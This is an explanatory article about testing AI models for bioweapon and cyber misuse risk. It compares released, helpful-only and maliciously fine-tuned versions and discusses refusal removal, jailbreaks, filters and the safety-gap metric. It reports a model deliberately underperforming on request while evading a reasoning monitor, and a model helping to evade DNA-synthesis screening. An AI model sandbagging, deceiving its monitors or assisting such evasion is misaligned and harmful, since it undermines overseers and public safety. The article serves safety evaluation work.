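# Helpful-only or fine-tuned: which version of an AI model to test for misuse risk

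## What a misuse test measures, and why the released model is the wrong one to test

Before releasing a powerful AI model, developers test how much it could help someone cause serious harm, especially by building a biological or chemical weapon or carrying out a major cyberattack. They can test the version the public will use, which declines many dangerous requests, or a "helpful-only" version, which almost never declines for safety reasons. They can also train the model to be good at the dangerous task before testing it. The same test can give very different results on these versions, so the choice of version can decide whether a company treats a model as dangerous.

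### How developers build a model

A large language model consists mainly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns input text into output text. Training adjusts these weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make similar predictions more accurate. Most of a model's broad knowledge of subjects such as virology comes from this stage.

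A model fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller amount of chosen material, such as questions paired with good answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores its attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. People in the field often call both methods "fine-tuning". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its most capable models, describes using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length before answering, try different strategies and recognize their mistakes.

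Post-training is also where a model learns to refuse. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) distinguish this "safety post-training" from removing a dangerous ability altogether, which they say researchers have not yet managed to do. So a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen will usually still have the relevant knowledge in its weights.

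Developers often have no refusal-free copy of a model left over from a step between helpfulness training and refusal training. They may train for both aims at once, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) points out, and then they have to make a helpful-only model specially for testing.

The remaining protections sit outside the weights. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one of them, the safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system that detects when someone is asking the main model for something dangerous. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked this way and sent to a less capable model instead. The same weights can also be released with different filters. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, these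 two later models have identical weights, but the public gets Fable with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users get Mythos with looser ones.

A model's safeguards are refusal training, filters, monitoring, account bans and user vetting. Developers combine them so that one can catch what another misses, which the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The full set is in place only under hosted access, where the model runs on the developer's or a partner's computers and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without the filters and retrain it.

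### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how much a model could help a particular kind of person cause a particular harm. The kind of person matters a good deal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which AI can supply missing rungs. A state laboratory already has most of the rungs, while a novice has few and would still lack materials and practical skill even with good instructions from a model.

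The cheapest evaluations are automated and consist of sets of questions or longer tasks that the model carries out with software tools. One set that OpenAI uses contains 322 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but they become less informative as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk.

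Developers also ask specialists to probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had experts in biological and chemical defence develop attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that a world-leading expert might offer). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields.

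The most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, which compare how well people do with and without the model. CSIS describes two. In one, non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage procedure. Today's models are much stronger, so the second result offers little reassurance about them, but the two trials do show that better performance on written protocols doesn't always mean better performance in the lab.

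Companies use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two such levels. "High" requires safeguards before release, and "Critical" also requires them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical, for its hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1, covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use such weapons. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached this threshold. It treats recent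 models as though they had, and applies classifiers, access controls, a bounty programme for finding ways round the safeguards, and security against theft of the weights.

### Capability and residual risk

Misuse tests can measure a model's capability, meaning what it can do, or its residual risk, meaning what a user can get out of it with the safeguards in place. People often confuse the two. In Shah and colleagues' approach, capability evaluations establish whether a model needs safeguards, and attempts to break the safeguards establish whether they are good enough.

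Models with similar knowledge can differ widely in how often they comply with dangerous requests. Bowen and colleagues compared several leading models of 2024 on chemistry questions relevant to weapons. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered about 70–75% correctly. When the researchers rewrote questions as openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with only 10–15%. The compliance test used only 39 requests, so the exact rates are imprecise, but the gap is wide.

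In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found something similar across twelve commercial models. Models with comparable knowledge differed markedly in how well they resisted a persistent questioner. When the most resistant models did comply, their answers were no less usable than those of the others, so a model's strong refusals are poor evidence that it lacks ability.

Bowen and colleagues draw out what the combinations mean for release:

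| | The model reliably refuses dangerous requests | The model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **It has dangerous capabilities** | Hosted access may be acceptable with restrictions; an open-weight release is not | The developer needs stronger safeguards before any release |
| **It lacks dangerous capabilities** | Hosted access and open-weight release are both likely to be safe | Release may be safe, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model |

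A developer who tests only the released model learns whether it refuses harmful requests, but may not learn how much it could help if it complied. For an open-weight release, that capability is nearly all that matters, because people who download the model can remove its refusals.

### What refusals do to a score

A model that refuses every question on a biology test scores zero, and so does a model that has no knowledge of biology. A tester who looks only at the score can't tell them apart, although the one that refuses might be able to guide a novice through growing a virus.

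Real cases come close to this. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 refused every one of the company's long biology tasks. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes models from which researchers had deleted selected weights. Some of these models refused almost everything to do with harm, which made it impossible to tell whether the underlying abilities had survived.

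Partial refusal is harder to notice and can still reverse a test's conclusion. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge that is rarely published. The most common answers of human experts score 80%, which OpenAI uses as its warning line. Astra got 38 questions right, or 63.33%, but it had refused many questions or answered them only in part. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, Astra gained another 16 right answers and its score rose to 90.00%, though it is unclear how many of the 16 the model could have answered. On OpenAI's three other tests for the same threshold, this adjustment did not move the model across the line.

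Counting refusals as successes is a sensible precaution, and OpenAI presents the adjusted figure as an upper bound. But the bound gets looser as refusals increase. If a model refuses everything, its true score could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the tester learns nothing about it from the test.

Dropping the refused questions and scoring the rest is no better if the model refuses the questions that matter most. LatchBio found that refusals clustered in areas such as pathogen biology. A tester can also use only questions too mild to trigger a refusal, as Bowen and colleagues did to estimate knowledge in their comparison. But they drew on a collection called WMDP, and Epoch AI observes that many of its questions resemble a science quiz more than the practical work of making a weapon.

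Filters also complicate testing because the answer may come from a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, describes a test in which the company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on graduate-level science questions and sent each blocked question to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The score was 93.18% with Opus 4.8's answers included and 55.56% with blocked questions counted as failures. The lower score fairly describes what a user could get from Fable 5 alone, but neither score measures what Fable 5 is capable of.

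### How much the tester does for the attacker

Testers can avoid this problem by using a model that does not refuse. They then have to decide how much of the attacker's work to do in advance, and the three candidate models can be ranked by that amount.

A tester using the released model has to talk it out of its refusals and get past the filters, just as a real attacker would. This is the right set-up for measuring residual risk, but a real attacker may have far more time and patience than a test team. Shah and colleagues therefore favour giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards.

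A tester who uses a helpful-only model assumes that the attacker has already beaten the safeguards, and measures what the attacker could then get from the model, without adding any dangerous skill to it. Anthropic used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 in much of its biological testing because red teaming, uplift trials and some automated tests were prone to what it calls "refusal-based underperformance". OpenAI used a helpful-only model to test whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in biology.

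In task-specific fine-tuning, the tester also does the engineering an attacker would do. The tester gathers material on the dangerous subject and trains the model on it, aiming to make the model as good at the task as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models and called it malicious fine-tuning.

Whichever version they choose, testers also have to decide on prompts, software tools and the number of attempts. Researchers call the work of bringing out a model's full ability, including any further training, elicitation. Too little effort on it will make any version look weaker than it is. OpenAI describes its results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound because better prompting, longer runs or fine-tuning might bring out more ability.

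Doing more of the attacker's work gives a more cautious test, but not always a more accurate one. If a developer fine-tunes a model for weapons work and nobody outside the company could do the same, it may restrict the model because of an ability that no user can reach. If it stops at the helpful-only model and then publishes the weights, it may miss what a capable group could build from them. How much of the attacker's work to do therefore depends on a threat model, which is a stated account of who might misuse the system, with what access, skill and money, and to what end.

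## The helpful-only model: how it is obtained and what it can show

A helpful-only model is a version of an AI model that answers dangerous requests about as readily as harmless ones but has had no extra training in dangerous skills.

Some evaluators call the helpful-only model "railfree". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests new models for biological risks, uses the term in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* for a model whose filters are off and which no longer shows the refusals it learned in training. Other versions of a model can look much like a railfree one and give misleading results.

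### Versions that are easy to confuse with it

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, has not learned to refuse. But it also hasn't learned to follow instructions, reason through a long problem or use software tools, so it would fail many tests that the finished model could pass. A helpful-only model has been trained in these skills after pre-training.

A released model with its filters switched off can still refuse, because refusal training changed its weights. OpenAI turned off its biology filters so that SecureBio could test GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from June 2026. One task was to get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA-synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task outright. The railfree version set a new high score on it, although the method it found would be inconvenient for a real attacker. Switching off the filters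 alone would not have shown the model's ability on this task.

A user can also get a model to stop refusing with a prompt known as a jailbreak. This doesn't change the weights, and the effect may last for only one question or conversation. Jailbreaks can also make answers worse, so a jailbroken model's poor score may be due to the jailbreak. When outside testers find a jailbreak, OpenAI checks how many more forbidden requests the model accepts, and then how much its performance has dropped.

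Vetted customers sometimes get a version that refuses less than the ordinary released model but more than a helpful-only one. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6, for biology and drug development, is an example. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra and no additional training, but it answers more of the questions whose answers could be used for either science or harm. It still refuses requests for help with making biological weapons.

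On OpenAI's 60-question laboratory test, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. Astra scores 63.3% if refusals count as wrong and 90.0% if they count as right, while Rosalind scores 78.3% and 85.0%. Rosalind's lower refusal rate narrows the range of possible scores from about 27 percentage points to 7. Its upper score is also lower than Astra's, which suggests that Astra could not have correctly answered every question it refused, though the difference is only three questions. A true helpful-only version would have almost no range because it would refuse almost nothing.

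"Pre-mitigation model" is the term closest in meaning to "helpful-only model". Bowen and colleagues use it for a model with no safety measures, which refuses nothing and is at least about as capable as the finished model on uncontroversial subjects. The two terms can refer to different models when a developer protects a model by limiting what it knows. If a company leaves documents about biological weapons out of pre-training, for example, a helpful-only version of the model would answer every question but would still lack whatever those documents could have taught it.

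### How developers make one

A developer can obtain a helpful-only model by copying its main model before that model learns to refuse, then training the copy further for helpfulness alone. The copy has no refusals to remove, but it misses anything useful that the main model learns after the split. The developer then has to repeat that training on the copy or accept a test model that may be weaker than the one it releases.

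The other way is to take the finished model, or a late version of it, and briefly train it further, rewarding compliance. OpenAI did this with its open-weight gpt-oss models, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the extra training removed refusals without harming the models' abilities. The test model keeps nearly everything the finished model learned, so the two are easier to compare. SecureBio had such a pair for GPT-5.6 Sol, consisting of the launch candidate and a railfree version of the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

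A developer that trains a model for helpfulness and refusal at the same time cannot get a helpful-only version by branching off before refusal training. Safety work also now reaches into most of training. OpenAI made changes to improve GPT-6 Astra's behaviour at stages from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so there may be no checkpoint of such a model from before safety work began.

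Making a helpful-only model also creates a security risk, because anyone who stole it would have the model's full abilities with no refusals to overcome. Bowen and colleagues warn that this risk is greatest at organisations that handle several versions of a model or keep unprotected weights for research.

### The proposal to report both results

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed that companies report safety tests run before and after safeguards are added. The earlier tests measure capability and the later ones measure residual risk, though the later ones give only a lower bound on the harm, because someone may still find a jailbreak that the testers missed.

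The proposal sorts models into the four combinations of capability and refusal in the previous section's table. For a model that is dangerous but refuses reliably, Bowen and colleagues would allow restricted hosted access only if the company protects the weights from theft. They would also want highly reliable safeguards before the company lets customers fine-tune the model through an API, because customers can use fine-tuning to undo refusals.

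FAR.AI's shorter account, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, sorts four models from 2024. It classes a model as dangerous if it answers at least 60% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and as poorly protected if it complies with at least 20% of openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both met the threshold for dangerous, but only GPT-4o also met the one for poorly protected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at about 55% accuracy, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, at about 45%, met neither, which suggested they might be safe even with broader access.

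The researchers say they chose these thresholds arbitrarily, and the outcome depends on them. If the accuracy threshold were 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would join o1 among the models classed as too dangerous for open-weight release. The exercise shows how two numbers could be used to make a decision, but it can't establish the point at which a model becomes dangerous.

Few companies published both numbers at the time. Bowen and colleagues found that OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but didn't say how often they still refused, and Google reported only on the protected version of Gemini 1.5. Meta's account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1 was one sentence long, and DeepSeek's document for its V3 model contained no safety evaluation. Independent evaluators also mostly tested protected models, possibly because companies didn't give them access to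 other versions.

Bowen and colleagues want companies to share their test results for unprotected models with approved government bodies, use standard definitions, and publish at least whether a model passed each threshold. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* adds that government AI security institutes should be able to test these models themselves, under strict security.

### Measuring the safety gap

Later in 2025, the same four researchers combined knowledge and compliance into one score. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the score, which they call effective dangerous capability, as follows:

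effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

Accuracy is the share of questions on a dangerous subject that the model answers correctly, and the compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that it agrees to help with. The safety gap is the model's score without safeguards minus its score with them.

The table works through two imaginary models. All its numbers are invented, and it assumes that removing the safeguards leaves accuracy unchanged.

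| Invented example | Accuracy | Compliance with safeguards | Compliance without | Score with safeguards | Score without | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.024 | 0.540 | 0.516 |
| Larger model | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.024 | 0.760 | 0.736 |

With safeguards on, the two models look equally safe because the larger one knows more but refuses slightly more often. Without safeguards, the larger model is clearly more dangerous.

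Dombrowski and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They tested Meta's Llama 3 family, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's smaller Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy on biology questions rose from around 55% in the smallest Llama model to about 85% in the largest. Removing safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised the Llama models' compliance with dangerous biology requests from typically under 5% to up to 95%.

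The original Llama models therefore scored below 0.05 whatever their size, except the 70-billion-parameter model, which complied fairly often even with its safeguards in place. Among the altered versions, larger models scored higher. A developer that tested only the original versions would have seen little sign that its larger models were becoming more dangerous.

The score multiplies accuracy on mild multiple-choice questions by compliance on open-ended dangerous ones, which assumes that a model is equally good at answering both. If models are worse at the dangerous questions, the score is too high, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Guessing also inflates the score. Each multiple-choice question has four options, so a model that knew nothing but always complied would score about 0.25. The study covers only two model families, both now old. The widening gap is good evidence that refusals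 can hide growing knowledge, but the scores are not estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed.

### How OpenAI and SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI relied on GPT-6 Astra's scores, adjusted for refusals, for the High threshold in biology, which concerns help for novices. The Critical threshold concerns helping experts develop new threats or doing the work without a human. For that threshold, OpenAI also reported scores from a helpful-only version, because it had trained Astra to refuse in many of the relevant areas. OpenAI already treats Astra as High in biology, so a more exact score on the High tests would probably not have changed its safeguards.

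Three of the Critical tests have scores for both versions:

| What the model had to predict | GPT-6 Astra | Helpful-only version | OpenAI's warning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

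The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on one, and neither version reached a warning line. Refusals evidently did not lower scores much on these tasks. But OpenAI chose the tasks as safer stand-ins for dangerous design work, so Astra may have been unlikely to refuse them.

The choice of version matters more when the task itself is dangerous. SecureBio gave Astra the same DNA-screening task that GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate had refused. Astra's helpful-only version scored 0.728, and GPT-5.6 Sol's scored 0.726. Astra's version also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks on both grading criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer would be efficient and reliable in practice.

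SecureBio used the helpful-only version for only some of its tests. Its scores for biological knowledge, including 57.8% on a virology test, came from a pre-release version that could refuse questions. SecureBio left refused questions out of the calculation, so the scores may not cover the most dangerous subjects.

Other settings can distort a comparison. OpenAI first published a score of 61.6% for Astra on SecureBio's test of highly specialised biology. Infobae reports that OpenAI later corrected this to 59.2% because Astra could search the web during the test and the models it was compared with could not.

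### What OpenAI discloses about the versions

OpenAI identifies which of its Critical biology scores come from the helpful-only version, but doesn't explain alongside them how it made that version or how often the version still refuses. Readers therefore can't tell whether the lower score on the protein test is due to chance, remaining refusals or damage from the extra training.

The cybersecurity results are harder to interpret. OpenAI doesn't mention a helpful-only version in its account of those tests, which led to Astra's Critical rating, but some safeguards were almost certainly off. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, yet when OpenAI tried previously reported jailbreaks against the protected system, none produced a qualifying attack on the same test.

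OpenAI reports how much its cyber safeguards limit Astra. The model's completion rate on a set of tasks that involved writing code to demonstrate a security flaw was 2.4% under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a looser configuration for vetted defenders. But Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of cyber requests under Daybreak Blue, so that configuration is still far from helpful-only.

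Outside evaluators can fill some of these gaps. SecureBio's policy is to disclose which model configurations it could use in each evaluation and to say publicly if its access was inadequate.

### How comparing versions exposed weak refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model with different safeguards. On the DNA-screening task, their refusal rates were:

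| Version | Biology filters | Refusals trained into the model | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full production safeguards | On | Present | 100% |
| Filters off, first version | Off | Present but weak on this task | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | Off | Strengthened | 100% |
| Railfree | Off | Removed | 0% |

The fully protected system blocked every request, so testing it alone would have revealed no problem. Testing the railfree version could not have revealed the problem either, because that version is supposed to comply. SecureBio discovered that almost all the blocking depended on the filters only by switching them off and leaving the model's own refusals in place. Earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request on this task without filters.

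This matters because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, or OpenAI might turn them off for a trusted customer. The next protection would be the model's own refusals, and the model almost never refused on this task.

A count of refusals also misses some of what the first version did. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping to evade the screening. That reduced the immediate danger, but a user could still have applied the advice to a harmful sequence.

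SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after it received access. OpenAI then supplied the updated version, which refused every request with the filters off. This is good evidence that the repair worked on the DNA-screening task, but weaker evidence about other dangerous tasks, because OpenAI knew which behaviour SecureBio had reported.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the tests behind the High and Critical biology ratings. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card's statement that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". That fits what SecureBio found, although the quoted statement does not mention SecureBio's test.

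The newer model's railfree version scored 69.8% on the DNA-screening task, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra's, so the underlying ability had changed little. But for a time the newer model was far more likely to attempt the task.

### Limits of a helpful-only test

Some supposedly unrestricted models still refuse requests. Bowen and colleagues found that Meta had described certain models in its cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails" even though they kept declining requests. A low score from such a model, like one from the released model, could reflect either refusals or a lack of ability. Developers could resolve this ambiguity by publishing the helpful-only version's refusal rate on each test.

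Removing refusals can also damage a model. Dombrowski and colleagues compared altered and original Llama models on harmless trivia questions. Versions altered by further training typically gave answers rated 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage in larger models. Another method of removing refusals caused no such loss. The damage did not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, so a better check is to give the helpful-only and released models harmless tasks of the same kind as the dangerous ones, such as planning an ordinary laboratory experiment. If the helpful-only version does worse, its scores on the dangerous tasks are probably too low.

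Training a model to comply does not guarantee that it will try its hardest, because it might also hold back without refusing. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to do badly on a set of questions about dangerous subjects, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. This tested what Astra could do on request and is not evidence that it underperformed in its other tests.

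Even a helpful-only model that always complies and does its best has only the skills it has already learned. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%. Someone with access to the weights could train the model on similar tasks, and a helpful-only test doesn't measure how much the model would improve.

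## What training for the dangerous task adds: the gpt-oss experiment

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models. Anyone can download the weights and retrain them, so before the release OpenAI retrained one of the models as an attacker might. It removed the refusals from the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, trained it further in biology or hacking, and tested how dangerous it had become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment and calls the method malicious fine-tuning (MFT).

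In gpt-oss, specialist training seems to have added little in either field. Some later models have gained more from it.

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated the danger from how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that a determined attacker will modify that version. More recently, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats testing under adversarial fine-tuning (another name for the same method) as necessary before an open-weight release.

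Researchers who design defences sometimes use "malicious fine-tuning" more narrowly. In *A Few Steps Further* (2026), for example, the attacker wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still generally capable. The attacker in OpenAI's experiment also tries to make the model better at the harmful task. A defence against the narrower attack would not necessarily stop someone from training new skills into a model.

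### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

Wallace and colleagues assume a skilled attacker who knows machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and can collect specialist training data. They also assume a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars. This attacker lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but can do a lot of further training on a published one.

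The attacker's seven-figure budget is in the same range as the computing cost of training gpt-oss-120b itself. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Failed experiments, data and staff would add to the bill. Even so, a lack of expertise probably stops this attacker from building such a model as much as a lack of money does.

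The novices in OpenAI's High threshold for biology are much less skilled than this attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that putting together some of their training data probably took more expertise than a novice has. The assumed attacker is still consistent with the threshold if a skilled group retrains the model and then shares it with novices.

OpenAI also tracks whether its models can speed up AI research. Wallace and colleagues did not maliciously fine-tune gpt-oss for this category, because the model was far from the High level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

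### Removing refusals, then adding skill

OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until its refusal rate on them fell to nearly 0%. Its scores held up on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But GPQA is multiple-choice, so it could have missed the kind of damage that Dombrowski and colleagues found in the Llama models.

OpenAI tested this helpful-only version and also made two specialised ones. For biology, it trained the model to search the web while answering and gave it specialist material, including practice at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Early experiments had shown that the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding these mistakes. For cybersecurity, the model practised on hacking challenges, using a computer terminal and a web browser.

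OpenAI used the reinforcement-learning system it uses for its own reasoning models, along with its most effective internal methods. Few attackers would have tools that good. OpenAI did not release the retrained weights.

### What OpenAI compared it with

OpenAI compared the retrained model with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models from Chinese developers. Attackers could already download these, so the comparison gave an idea of how much gpt-oss would add to what was available.

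The other comparison was with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below the High level in both biology and cybersecurity. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 and treated its scores as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the hosted model by jailbreaking it or splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking parts. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary o3 because it refused only 0.7% of the time.

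OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning on the comparison models. It used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get around the open-weight models' refusals, and mostly ran those models without web access. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what browsing would add to an open model.

The unequal treatment makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its open-weight rivals than it was, which is a cautious error when deciding whether to release a model. The comparison with o3 has the same limitation, because o3 might also have improved with training in biology. A score below o3's shows only that gpt-oss was behind o3 as OpenAI had built it.

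### Biology: large gains on one test, and still below experts on others

OpenAI used four main biology tests of its own:

| What the test covers | Expert level | The retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the expert level; the released model scored 0% |
| Multiple-choice questions on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% for the experts' consensus answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two |
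| Finding the mistake in a published laboratory protocol | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| Finding the mistake in an unpublished protocol that experts had used themselves | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below |

The score rose most on the first test, but it started at zero because the released gpt-oss refused every question. Once the model stopped refusing, its answers scored above the expert level.

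The retrained model did worse on the two protocol tests, which are closer to what a person needs when an experiment fails. OpenAI had trained it specifically to find errors in protocols, but it still scored below the experts. It scored below o3 on three of the four tests and one percentage point above o3 on the multiple-choice test. In the model card, where OpenAI used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 had the top score on the multiple-choice test too.

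SecureBio ran four further tests of biological knowledge, on which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3–5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. SecureBio also probed the models by hand and set them longer design tasks. OpenAI reports that, over the whole assessment, SecureBio found the retrained model less reliable and less thorough than o3.

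Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. OpenAI tested them itself and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, in its version for the machine-learning conference ICLR, concludes that the release did limited new harm. This conclusion about real-world harm rests mostly on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous work.

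### Where the biology gains came from

Retraining stopped the model from refusing, made it better at using the web, and gave it practice on specialist material. Any of these changes could have raised the biology scores. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the first two.

The test results fit this. The released model had refused often only on the long-answer test, so removing refusals can explain the jump there but not much on the other three. Specialist practice apparently helped little, since the model stayed below expert level even on the kind of protocol problem it had trained for.

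Browsing is harder to classify because the released gpt-oss could already use a web browser, and the retraining made it better at it. A tester could get at least part of the same gain by giving a helpful-only model a browser, without further training. For gpt-oss in biology, a helpful-only test with good web access would probably have come fairly close to the result of malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI also tried having several copies of the model answer each question and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the score on the multiple-choice test of practical knowledge.

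Wallace and colleagues then tested whether filtering gpt-oss's pre-training data had made it worse at biology. OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the data and cut several biology collections by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but had not gone through the same cuts, after removing o4-mini's refusals. In biology, gpt-oss did about as well as they would have expected without the cuts.

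Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology texts. The evidence is weak, because the two models may have differed in other ways. They also say that further pre-training, including on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might have made the model more dangerous.

### Cybersecurity: almost no gain

For hacking, OpenAI used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a weakness in a program or website to recover hidden text called the flag. It trained gpt-oss on 264 of them, mostly at high-school and university level, and kept the professional-level ones for testing. A model got credit for a challenge if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

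The training slightly raised the score on professional challenges, but the increase was within the margin of error. The retrained model scored three percentage points below o3.

OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain several steps into a complete attack. Every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that there was some success with hints, but OpenAI's model card reports none.

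None of the changes that had helped in biology helped in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss had never refused a cybersecurity test, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model made no attempt to use it 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

Practice on a few hundred more hacking challenges made little difference. Wallace and colleagues examined the failures and found that most had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, gave up on promising approaches too early and sometimes guessed the flag. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so the result did not surprise the researchers.

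The researchers tried two other ways to improve the model's performance. In one, gpt-oss learned from successful solutions by a stronger internal model. In the other, it proposed several possible next steps and picked the best. Neither raised the score by more than four percentage points.

### How many attempts would it take?

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would go with a formula for the percentage of challenges that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts:

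success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*))

Here *p* is the estimated chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *α* reflects how much each new attempt adds. If *α* is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to fail the same way each time, so repeating the attempt helps less.

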